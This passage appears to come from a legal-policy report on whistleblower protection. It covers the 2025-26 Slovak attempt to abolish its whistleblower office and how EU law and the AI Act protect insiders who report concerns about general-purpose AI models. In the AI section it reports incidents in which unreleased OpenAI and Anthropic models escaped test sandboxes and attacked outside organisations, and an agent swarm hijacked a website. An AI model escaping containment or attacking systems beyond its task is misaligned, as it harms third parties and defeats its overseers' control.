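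Money does not stop the retaliation. The French police officer who received the warning was punished twice more, once for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee without telling his superiors and once for speaking to the press. He had made his first reports in 2018. Administrative courts annulled all three sanctions, but a further appeal was still pending in 2026. An adviser who recommends rulings to the appeal court's judges thought the series of sanctions could amount to "administrative harassment".

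Even a fast and favourable court order protects the reporter only if the employer obeys it. A French municipal official reported the mayor to the judicial authorities, and the mayor ended the official's posting. An urgent-applications judge suspended the decision and ordered the mayor to take the official back. The mayor replied that trust was broken and that he had no intention of doing so.

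## The attempt to abolish Slovakia's office, 2025 to 2026

The Slovak office's power over employers extends to ministries, and using it against one of them nearly got the office abolished. Interior minister Matúš Šutaj Eštok reassigned police officers who were protected whistleblowers, which he could not lawfully do without the office's consent. In 2025 the office imposed a fine over three of them. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Government Abolishes Whistleblower Protection Office, Alarming EU and Civil Society* reports that it had already penalised him once for suspending protected officers without consulting it. *SaS Submits Own Bill to Repeal Law on UOO Transformation* (2026), by the Slovak news agency TASR, reports that the fine went to the ministry rather than the minister, and that the officers belonged to a group of investigators around Ján Čurilla.

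The interior ministry then drafted a bill to abolish the office, which still had open proceedings against the ministry. Šutaj Eštok denied that the Čurilla group was the reason, though he said the group best showed how far people could abuse the system. The timing casts doubt on his denial, but the government had wanted to change the rules on protected status since its bill of December 2023. It used the fast-track procedure again for the new bill, although it had said when it withdrew the earlier one that it would return to the subject through the ordinary legislative procedure, and Žilinka, the general prosecutor, had expected a proper consultation.

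### What the law would have changed

The government approved the bill at an extraordinary meeting on Saturday 22 November 2025. The bill would have replaced the existing office with an Office for the Protection of Victims of Crime and Whistleblowers on 1 January 2026. The new office would have inherited all the rights and duties of the old one and taken over the compensation of crime victims from the justice ministry.

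The posts of chair and deputy chair would have ended on the same day, cutting short Zuzana Dlugošová's seven-year term. The speaker of parliament would have appointed an acting head until parliament elected a new chair from the government's nominees. The opposition pointed out that the law set no deadline for that election.

The law would also have subjected existing protection to review. The government's first version let employers request a review of any decision to grant protection, including decisions made before the law took effect, and required the prosecutor or a higher authority to answer within 15 days. The final version replaced this procedure with a duty on prosecutors and administrative authorities to keep checking whether each report still qualified and whether the reporter had acted in good faith. They would have had to examine relevant information from the employer and cancel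 the protection if either condition was not met. EU Whistleblowing Monitor reported that employers could demand a review every six months, but the text quoted in the Constitutional Court's suspension order contains no such right.

Part of this addressed the prosecutors' complaint about honest reports that turn out not to qualify. But the two new sections gave the reporter no right to challenge a withdrawal of protection, and a worker whose protection was under constant review could never be sure of keeping it.

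### The government's reasons

The bill's explanatory report described insufficient rights for employers as one of the most glaring problems with the existing law. The government argued that the one-sided right to a review treated employers and employees unequally. In *House Passes Bill to Transform Whistleblower Protection Office*, the public broadcaster STVR quotes Šutaj Eštok as saying that people would no longer be able to use the office to shield selected individuals from responsibility, and that protection would from now on go "to those who deserve it".

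The ministry argued for the merger, saying that protection for victims and whistleblowers was less efficient because too many state bodies shared the work. It said a single authority could protect people at risk immediately and in a coordinated way.

President Peter Pellegrini, usually an ally of Prime Minister Robert Fico, answered both arguments when he vetoed the law. He accepted that a government may merge public bodies, and he shared the concern about abuse of protected status. But the law would move only compensation for victims of violent crime to the new office, leaving every other task concerning victims where it was and making the system more fragmented. It also transferred no experienced staff and no money for the compensation payments. The final version had greatly weakened the employers' role in reviews, so little remained of the original reason for urgency. Pellegrini concluded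 that the law's main purpose seemed to be a poorly thought-out change of institution and personnel.

His criticism of the merger is persuasive, because a government that mainly wanted to help victims would be very unlikely to give an office only five weeks, and no staff or funds, to take over compensating them.

### From bill to law in three weeks

Slovak law allows the fast-track procedure only in extraordinary circumstances, when fundamental rights or security may be at risk or the state faces considerable economic damage. The government cited continuing harm to the dignity of victims and whistleblowers, but gave no actual cases. At 11.04 p.m. on 25 November, parliament voted to end the debate while dozens of members were still waiting to speak. It approved the fast track 14 minutes later.

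According to the opposition's petition to the Constitutional Court, the constitutional affairs committee refused to let Dlugošová speak. The human rights committee did not meet, because its coalition members stayed away.

Žilinka wrote to the speaker on 26 November and 4 December, objecting to the whole approach. On the evening of 8 December, two coalition members tabled an amendment that removed several of the points he had criticised and substantially changed the bill. Parliament passed the bill the next day by 78 votes to 57, according to Arab News' *Slovak parliament passes law to abolish whistleblower protection office*. Lucia Plaváková, an opposition member, complained of having only three hours to discuss the final version, according to bne IntelliNews' *Slovak parliament dismantles Whistleblowers Protection Office in another rift with EU*.

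Pellegrini vetoed the law on 11 December and asked parliament to reject all of it. Parliament overrode the veto the next day by 77 votes to 16, with one abstention (Hornak, 2025, *Slovak Lawmakers Override Veto on Whistleblower Office Overhaul*).

### The legal objections

Sixty-three opposition members argued that the law was a way to dismiss the head of the office, since the new office would do the same work for whistleblowers and the only change that mattered was who ran it. They also objected that a political appointee would immediately gain access to confidential files, and that employers could help undo the protection granted to people who had reported them.

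Žilinka agreed with much of this. He considered the breach of the fast-track rules serious enough to be unconstitutional, though he left the final decision to the court. He cited two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice on the early end of the chair's term. In 2014, the Court ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection supervisor's term early, because an authority may start to obey a government that can remove it at any time. In 2016, in a case about Spain's telecoms regulator, it held that an institutional reform does not by itself justify removing board members before their terms end.

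The comparison with Slovakia is close, but those judgments concerned EU laws with stronger requirements for the independence of regulators. The Whistleblower Directive's narrow test of independence does not cover the removal of an authority's head. The Court of Justice might well have extended its reasoning to whistleblower authorities, but it never had the opportunity to do so.

The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, warned the Commission in a letter on 28 November that the bill might affect ongoing cases retroactively and harm the protection of EU money. A text adopted by the European Parliament (2026) cites the letter.

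### The suspension

The opposition filed its petition on 10 December, the day after the first vote, and updated it after parliament overrode the veto. The speed mattered because, in 2024, the Constitutional Court had refused to suspend a law that replaced the public broadcaster's management. It refused because the law had taken effect on the day the petition against it arrived, and suspending it would not have brought the old management back.

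This time the court acted before the law had appeared in the official gazette. It reasoned that a law abolishing an institution has its full effect the moment it comes into force, so a later ruling may be unable to repair the damage. It also compared the two possible mistakes. The rules would change twice in a short time if it let the law take effect and later struck it down, but only once, somewhat later, if it suspended the law and then upheld it.

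The court reasoned that the state had in effect invited people to report by offering them protection, and could suddenly change the terms for those who had already reported only if there was an adequate public interest. The law had no transitional rules, so the new reviews would probably have applied to them too.

On 17 December the court suspended the entire law because the doubts about the procedure affected all of it. The gazette published the law the next day and the court's order on 23 December, nine days before the law was due to take effect. Dlugošová stayed in her post. Grajcarová's *Constitutional Court Suspends Law Replacing Whistleblowers Protection Office* reports that the interior ministry called the suspension temporary and expected the court to uphold the law eventually.

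### The Commission, the money and the repeal

In January 2026 the European Commission opened infringement case INFR(2026)2012 by sending Slovakia a letter of formal notice. The Commission was concerned that the law breached the Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Commission could also put pressure on Slovakia through the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. In return for money from the fund, Slovakia had promised to meet a series of milestones, including having a functioning Whistleblower Protection Office. Pellegrini had warned about this in his veto, and so had the office. On 12 February the deputy prime minister's office announced that final approval of Slovakia's sixth payment, worth €590 million, was on hold because of the law. The Commission would wait for the Constitutional Court's decision, according to TASR's *UOO* (the Slovak abbreviation for the Whistleblower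 Protection Office).

The coalition gave in within five weeks. Fico said the government stood by the law but had to respect the court's ruling, which had left it in a "legislative deadlock". On 17 March parliament repealed the law through a Criminal Code amendment that also made it an offence to damage war graves and Holocaust memorials. The opposition member Ondrej Dostál had feared this kind of shortcut and submitted a separate repeal bill days earlier.

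In STVR's *Lawmakers Repealed Law Establishing Office that Was Intended to Replace UOO*, Robert Puci, who leads one of the coalition's parliamentary groups, said the coalition had withdrawn the law "for now" because the EU would otherwise have demanded back all earlier recovery payments as well. Tibor Gašpar, one of the two members behind the December amendment, called the repeal pragmatic and said nobody was preparing a new bill.

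Pellegrini signed the repeal on 23 March, and his office said events had proved his veto right, according to TASR's *President Signs Amendment to Penal Code That Scraps Replacement of UOO*. The repeal took effect the next day. On 6 May the Constitutional Court closed the case without ruling on the merits, because the challenged law no longer existed. Its second order, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* PL. ÚS 19/2025-152, explains that the court can sometimes continue when a new law keeps the essence of the old one, but here parliament had repealed everything. The Commission closed its own case on 8 July, according to ta3's *Eurokomisia ukončila konanie voči Slovensku. Ocenila, že štát bleskovo zrušil rušenie ÚOO* (2026).

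On 12 October 2026 Šutaj Eštok announced that he had asked the general prosecutor's office to withdraw the police officers' protection as soon as possible, saying the criminal case behind it had been closed and was "made up". The office replied that protection still lasts the usual three years after criminal proceedings, even if nobody has proved a crime, according to STVR's *Interior Minister Criticized Over Call to Withdraw Police Officers Whistleblower Status*. Under the existing law, prosecutors need a statutory ground to end protection, even when a minister asks them to.

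### Which safeguards worked

The guarantees in the office's own statute did not stop the law. Parliament can dismiss the chair only for losing the clean record the post requires, for restricted legal capacity, for holding an incompatible post, or for not doing the job for six months, but the coalition needed none of these grounds to abolish the post. The limits on fast-track legislation did not stop the law either, because the majority that wanted it also decided whether the conditions were met, and the veto delayed it by one day.

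The Constitutional Court was the only domestic institution that stopped the law. It acted in time partly because the opposition moved quickly and the law had a fixed start date. If a majority published such a law on the day of the vote, with immediate effect, the court might act too late.

The repeal depended mostly on outside pressure. Without the threat to the recovery money, the coalition could have left the law suspended and waited for a judgment it expected to be in its favour. The infringement case alone would probably have moved too slowly, since most of the fines for late transposition came more than three years after the Commission's first letters. The court's suspension and the frozen payment reinforced each other, because the Commission was waiting for a judgment and the coalition could not predict when it would come.

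The recovery fund is due to make its last payments by the end of 2026, so the Commission will not be able to use it as leverage again, although it can attach conditions to other EU money. No court has decided whether a government may remove the head of a whistleblower authority by reorganising it. A future coalition could try again to abolish the office with a proper consultation and a longer transition, which would remove the objections that were easiest to prove.

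### How firmly the French and Irish bodies are anchored

France's Défenseur des droits would be much harder to abolish, because it has its own article in the constitution. Amending the constitution normally takes a referendum or a three-fifths majority of both houses of parliament sitting together. The Défenseur's work with whistleblowers is less secure, because it is based on an organic law and an ordinary law, which parliament can amend. However, the Constitutional Council must review any change to an organic law before it takes effect.

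Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner has no such protection. An ordinary act created the post and another could abolish it. The Commissioner still has some security because the same person is also the Ombudsman, who can be removed only by a vote of both houses of parliament on grounds of misbehaviour, incapacity or bankruptcy. A government that wanted a different Commissioner could separate the two posts by statute, but this would probably attract attention because the Ombudsman is an older and better-known institution.

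The Défenseur and the Irish Commissioner have not given their governments as strong a reason to attack them. The Défenseur's certificates are not binding and the Commissioner mostly passes reports on, while the Slovak office could stop a minister from moving his own police officers. The Slovak office had the most power over employers of the three, but it was protected only by an ordinary statute and had no older institution to support it. A state that copies the Slovak consent rule should also protect the term of the office's head in its constitution, because the rule will eventually bring the office into conflict with a minister.

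## Deciding whether a concern about a general-purpose AI model is covered

The protections described so far apply to a worker at an AI company only if the law covers both the concern and the worker. An adviser would first ask whether the conduct breaches the AI Act and, if not, whether national law protects reports about lawful but dangerous conduct. They would then check whether the worker works under EU law and whether secrecy rules limit what the worker may hand over.

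### Duties that a provider might breach

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which broadly means that their capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm, such as to public health or security.

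The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. An insider may know that a training run has passed it when nobody outside the company does. The table pairs the duties for these models in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* with invented examples of possible breaches.

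| Duty for models with systemic risk | What an insider might see |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Managers cancel the tests to meet a launch date |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model | The company finds a serious risk and releases the model without safeguards |
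| Report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" | Executives hold back a report until after a funding round |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | Contractors can copy the model from a poorly secured server |

Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for people who work in AI uses weak cybersecurity as its example of a breach that an employee could safely report.

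Insiders can often tell better than a regulator whether a company reported an incident on time. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the hijacking but did not say exactly when OpenAI sent it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. An employee who knew when the company discovered the hijacking would know how long it waited to report it. The Commission's scientific advisers have also raised the concern that many incidents are never reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

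A company that breaks its own published safety policy does not necessarily breach the Act. The same is true of a company that breaks the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to show that they comply with Article 55. A signatory that ignores the code can no longer use it to show compliance, but it may still comply by other means. The adviser should therefore ask which statutory duty the broken promise relates to. If managers skipped an evaluation the company had promised, the worker should report the missing evaluation and mention the promise as evidence.

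### Article 87 and its start date

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). Article 87 covers the whole Act, so it also protects someone who reports a prohibited practice or a breach by a company that only uses AI.

According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission told potential whistleblowers that the Directive would not protect reports about the AI Act as such until 2 August 2026. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since 2 August 2025, so by the Commission's dates, a provider could break them for a year before people who reported it had this protection.

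The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but protection against retaliation comes from the national laws that transpose the Directive. Koivula and Koch warn that some states may be slow to bring the AI Act into those laws. A worker is safest where the national definition already covers any breach of EU law, as in France, or a failure to comply with any legal obligation outside the worker's own contract, as in Ireland. Workers in both countries have a good argument that national law covered AI Act breaches even before August 2026.

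The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, makes a broader argument for coverage before August 2026. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the AI Act is a product-safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. This still matters for anyone whose employer retaliated over a report made before then.

The argument is reasonable for AI systems in products such as machinery, because the Act regulates them much as other EU product rules do. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because the duties that apply to them look less like product rules. The Directive also lists the specific EU acts it covers in an annex, so a new law is not covered just because it resembles one of them. If AIWI were right, Article 87 would also have added little.

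The facts behind a concern about a general-purpose AI model may also breach another law that the Directive already covered. The Commission names product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security as possible examples. An engineer who reported in 2025 that a chatbot was revealing people's medical details could rely on data protection law without mentioning the AI Act.

### Models that are still in testing

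Some of the most serious concerns arise before a model is released. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before the public did. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

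Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over these exemptions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a closed test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found that the documents both companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information.

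Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, disagrees. In comments published in September by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, he argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

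The Commission has taken a position between these two. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. An unnamed official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if the model escapes and affects the EU market. This case-by-case approach doesn't give whistleblowers much certainty. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objects that it does not give companies legal certainty.

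The Commission has some support in the text. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a product or service counts as having placed the model on the market. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes much of its commercial software might struggle to rely on that exemption.

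Pistillo separates the question of internal use from a provider's duties for a model the Act already covers. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's "development", and signatories to the code of practice are expected to manage risk over the model's entire life, including the time before release. A provider that has released a model can therefore be in breach for what it did or failed to do during testing. This reasoning is less useful for a model that never leaves the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) says that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

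Suppose an engineer sees that a sandbox is badly built and reports it before anything gets out. A report is most useful then, but under the official's version, the Commission would not yet be enforcing the Act. The engineer's best argument is that the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen.

A theory that places the breach before the escape would help the engineer more. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, and if it does, its reasons should show which theory it prefers.

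### Reasonable grounds when the law is unsettled

The worker doesn't have to predict how the dispute will end, because the Directive's test of reasonable grounds also allows for reasonable mistakes about the law. The dispute probably helps the worker, because it would be hard to call the worker's belief unreasonable when the regulator had said the Act might apply.

The strength of this argument depends on the facts. A worker who reports a model that has escaped and damaged an outside company's systems can point to the Commission's statements and its requests for information. A worker who reports a model that staff use every day for commercial work can do the same, though the case is slightly weaker. Someone who reports a weakness in a sealed experiment has a harder case, since an official has said that the Commission won't enforce the Act at that stage. A company lawyer who knows the exemption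 well may also find it harder than a data engineer would to show that a mistake was honest.

The same test could help some people who reported before August 2026 and believed that the AI Act was product-safety law. But the Commission had publicly given a later date for protection, so anyone who had seen that notice would need a good reason, such as written legal advice, to believe they were already protected.

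The adviser should write a dated note of why the worker thinks the Act applies and attach copies of any official statements the worker relied on. The report itself should describe the facts that could bring the model under the Act: who uses it, for what work, whether the company sells anything that depends on it, and whether it has affected anyone outside the company. If a court later had to judge the worker's belief, it would then have a record made at the time.

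### Dangerous but lawful conduct

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most protection for private-sector workers in the United States depends on the worker reporting a specific type of wrongdoing. They think it is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government.

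This gap is smaller in the EU for the most capable models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, so a worker who thinks the safeguards are inadequate can often report a breach. The gap remains for less capable models, for testing that falls under the research exemption, and for companies that have done everything the Act requires but whose staff still consider the model unsafe. The Directive covers only breaches and conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, so workers in these cases depend on national law.

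French law covers the widest range of concerns, because its definition of a whistleblower includes a person who reports "a threat or harm to the public interest", separately from crimes and breaches of law. A 2022 reform removed the requirement that the threat or harm be serious. An engineer who found that a small model gave novices useful help in making a pathogen would not have to identify a rule the company had broken, but would still need facts to support the claim.

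Ireland's Act covers information which, in the worker's reasonable belief, tends to show that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. This clearly includes the pathogen example if the model is already in use. It is less clear whether the Act covers a disaster that the worker thinks has a one per cent chance of happening. An employer would say that such an event is not "likely", but the worker could answer that the Act requires a likely danger rather than a likely injury, and that people are in danger as soon as they are exposed to a serious risk. The worker's reading seems better, since someone who reports a faulty brake need not show that a crash is probable. The wording does not cover a model that manipulates voters or ruins small investors, unless the conduct also breaches a legal duty.

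Slovakia's law uses the term "anti-social activity", which appears broad enough to include some harmful conduct that breaks no law. But protected status, the stronger form of protection, is available only to people who report a crime or administrative offence. An employer would therefore not need the office's consent before dismissing someone who reported a lawful danger, and that worker would have to ask the office to suspend the dismissal afterwards.

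| | Wording that may cover lawful conduct | Main difficulty for an AI concern |
|---|---|---|
| France | A threat or harm to the public interest | Showing enough facts to support a prediction |
| Ireland | Likely danger to a person's health or safety | Harm that isn't physical; very unlikely disasters |
| Slovakia | Anti-social activity | No protected status without an offence |

All three are broader than California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. According to Sayidali and colleagues, SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

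The AI Office also invites people to report activities "that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", even if they do not breach the Act. But in a state with a narrow definition, a worker who reports such an activity in good faith could have no legal protection against dismissal.

### Contractors and staff outside the EU

The Directive also protects people who are not employees, which matters because AI companies hire outside specialists to evaluate their models. An evaluator who works for a separate firm is covered as a contractor's employee. The Directive also prohibits retaliation against the firm itself, such as cancelling its contract.

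Location is harder to assess. According to Koivula and Koch, EU law must govern the working relationship, whatever the worker's citizenship. They consider people covered if they are based in the EU, even under a non-EU contract, or if they are based elsewhere but have an EU employment contract.

The first half of that rule follows from ordinary EU law on employment contracts. An employer and employee may choose Californian law for their contract, but that choice cannot take away the mandatory protections of the country where the employee usually works. An engineer in Dublin therefore keeps Irish protection whichever law they choose. The second half is less certain, because national employment laws don't always extend to people who work abroad permanently. An Irish employee on a three-month assignment in San Francisco has a much better case than one who moved there five years ago.

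Staff hired and working in California are outside the Directive. They can report to the AI Office, and AIWI thinks some will want to because of the Office's expertise and promises of confidentiality. But the Office cannot protect them from retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* also notes. AIWI adds that some may qualify for US Securities and Exchange Commission protection if their information shows that the company misled its shareholders. Getting that protection takes a separate procedure, so they need an American lawyer before they report to the AI Office.

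Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Directive does not apply because Britain has left the EU. British law protects workers who report a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal obligation, including an obligation under another country's law. However, a report to a foreign authority generally has to meet stricter conditions than one to a listed British regulator. An engineer in London should ask a British lawyer about those conditions before reporting to the AI Office.

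These limits leave out many of the people who know most about the leading models. Their colleagues in the EU may learn of the same problem through their own work, and the Directive protects them if they report it. But the Directive would not protect a Californian employee whom the company punished as the suspected source.

### Trade secrets, contracts and national security

Almost everything an insider could report about an AI model is confidential. Under the Directive, a whistleblower may disclose a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal the breach. The test plan and the emails cancelling the test would probably be enough to reveal a missed safety evaluation. The worker would not need to copy the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and are its most valuable secret. Taking them could give the employer a strong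 argument that the disclosure went beyond what was necessary.

Koivula and Koch advise people who need to preserve evidence to photograph it with a personal device, because the employer might detect a screenshot on a work computer. A photograph may go unnoticed, but the worker still might not be allowed to take the material. An adviser should review the documents first and leave out any code, customer data or technical detail that the report doesn't need.

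An employer in the EU can't use a contract to remove the Directive's protection, so confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle than many employees think. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In the EU, such a promise could not stop someone from reporting a breach through a permitted channel. It might still restrict criticism that isn't a protected disclosure, such as an interview about the company's culture.

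Communications between lawyers and their clients remain confidential, so a worker who quotes the legal department's advice on whether the research exemption applies could get into trouble, even if the advice would be useful to the AI Office. The worker is safer describing how the company uses the model and letting the Office draw its own legal conclusion.

The national security exceptions do not prevent a report that a commercial chatbot could help someone build a weapon. They depend on official secrets and on how the system is used, not on how serious the danger is. The Directive leaves classified information to national law and generally excludes breaches of procurement rules in defence and security contracts. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

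It is harder to decide whether a concern is covered when a model is sold both to the public and to a defence ministry. The commercial version remains subject to the AI Act, but the worker may know of its weakness only from classified tests. French law, for example, excludes defence secrets entirely from its whistleblower protection. If the same weakness shows up in the commercial version, the worker should report it on that evidence and leave out the classified results.

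## Who receives a report about a general-purpose AI model

A worker can usually report wrongdoing to a public authority in their own country, but the EU enforces the duties on general-purpose AI models centrally. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce those duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build on models.

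### Models, systems and the 2026 amendments

The same company often makes both a model and a system, so workers can easily confuse the two. For example, a company might train a language model and sell a chatbot that runs on it. A breach concerns the model if managers skip a safety evaluation, but it concerns the system if the chatbot doesn't tell users that they are talking to a machine.

The 2024 Act already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June, made this power exclusive and extended it. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or a company in the same group. It also has sole charge of systems that form part of the very large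 online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. The designated platforms and search engines include YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain in charge of AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and of certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A company that uses a system falls under the AI Office's exclusive power only if it also provides the system or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

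| Subject of the report | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Safety tests, documentation or security of a general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot sold by the company that developed the model | AI Office |
| A system built into a designated platform | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that another company built on the model | National authority |
| A hospital's use of a chatbot it bought from the model's provider | National authority |
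| AI in a medical device, even if the model's provider made it | National authority |

Some of the duties don't apply yet. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models they placed on the market before August 2025 comply, and the Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A worker could therefore send an accurate report to the right authority before there is a breach it can act on. It helps to include the model's release date in the report.

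### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office has had its own whistleblower tool since 24 November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model or of a system that the AI Office supervises. The Commission's list of such people, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management or supervisory bodies. AIWI understands it to also cover contractors and suppliers.

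A reporter can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. According to the European Commission, the tool gives each reporter a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask questions and post updates without learning who the reporter is. Germany's federal reporting office already has a problem with anonymous reporters who never log in again. This could be a worse problem for the AI Office, because a technical allegation will almost always raise further questions.

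Three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI notes that the AI Office volunteered to meet the confidentiality standards the Directive sets for national authorities, which no EU body had done before. AIWI advised on the wording of the tool's policies, so it isn't a neutral source, but it says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

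The time limits are in Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*:

- confirmation of receipt within seven working days;
- a decision on whether the AI Office is competent within fourteen working days;
- feedback on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

An engineer who reports to the AI Office on Monday 1 February 2027 should get a confirmation by 10 February, learn by 19 February whether the matter falls within the Office's competence, and hear by early May what the Office is doing about it. The Office has promised a deadline for deciding on competence, which the Directive does not require of national authorities. The Directive does require them to confirm receipt within seven calendar days, slightly sooner than the Office has promised.

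The AI Office has committed to these limits, but the Directive does not legally require them because it regulates national authorities. If the Office misses the limits, the reporter can complain to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU bodies but cannot give them orders.

It is also less certain when the reporter may go public. The Directive protects reporters who go public after an external report brings no action in time, and this rule should also apply when the AI Office ignores a report. But the rule refers to the deadlines for national authorities, and an employer could argue that those deadlines never started to run. A worker in this position should get legal advice before speaking to a journalist.

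The AI Office refers reports outside its remit to the appropriate channels in the member states. Blueprint for Free Speech describes this as telling people when a national agency would be a better recipient. If the AI Office only gives advice, the worker has to file a second report. This may be better for a worker who wants to stay anonymous, because they can first check whether the national authority accepts anonymous reports.

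### Two other channels

The Commission runs two complaint channels alongside the whistleblower tool, and their names make them easy to confuse with it.

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Channel for downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People professionally connected to a provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build systems on someone else's model |
| Subject | General-purpose models, and systems the AI Office supervises | Only systems the AI Office supervises | Only general-purpose models |
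| Anonymous | Yes | No | No |

The complaint tool is based on Article 85 of the AI Act. The European Commission tells people not to use it to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of providers of general-purpose models. An engineer who used it to report a cancelled safety test would be using the wrong form and would have to give a name and contact details.

The third channel opened on 31 July 2026 for companies such as software firms whose products run on another company's model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a firm must email a signed form to the AI Office and explain why it qualifies. PPC Land reports that, under the channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the accused company can get access to the file to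 defend itself. A small firm that depends on the model may therefore hesitate to complain.

An outside researcher or a user who discovers that a model breaches Article 55 has no dedicated form for reporting it. They can write to the AI Office, but they can't use any of the three channels unless they work with the provider or build on its model. This gap is strange because outsiders have found many of the known weaknesses in these models. The gap matters less for employees, who have the best of the three channels.

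### Whether the company can see the report

Someone who reports anonymously may still be recognisable from the documents in the case file. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fining a model provider and does not mention whistleblowers. Once the Commission has sent the provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential information redacted. A few outside lawyers and technical experts chosen by the provider may normally see every document on the file without redactions, but they may not pass anything on to the provider.

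Anyone who voluntarily gave the Commission documents for the proceedings "agree[s]" that it may grant this access. This is hard to reconcile with the tool's promise to share identifying information only with consent. The Commission could honour both by removing names. In exceptional circumstances, it may also withhold all or part of a document if the harm to the person who supplied it would outweigh the defence's need for it. A worker who would probably lose their job seems to be someone this exception should protect, but the Commission decides case by case.

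The Commission can also ask the person who supplied a document to mark what is confidential, and may treat the document as not confidential if the person doesn't reply. If it then intends to disclose something the person wanted to keep confidential, the person has one week to object. An anonymous reporter who has stopped checking the inbox could miss both messages. Anyone who uses the tool should log in at least weekly until the case ends, which may take years.

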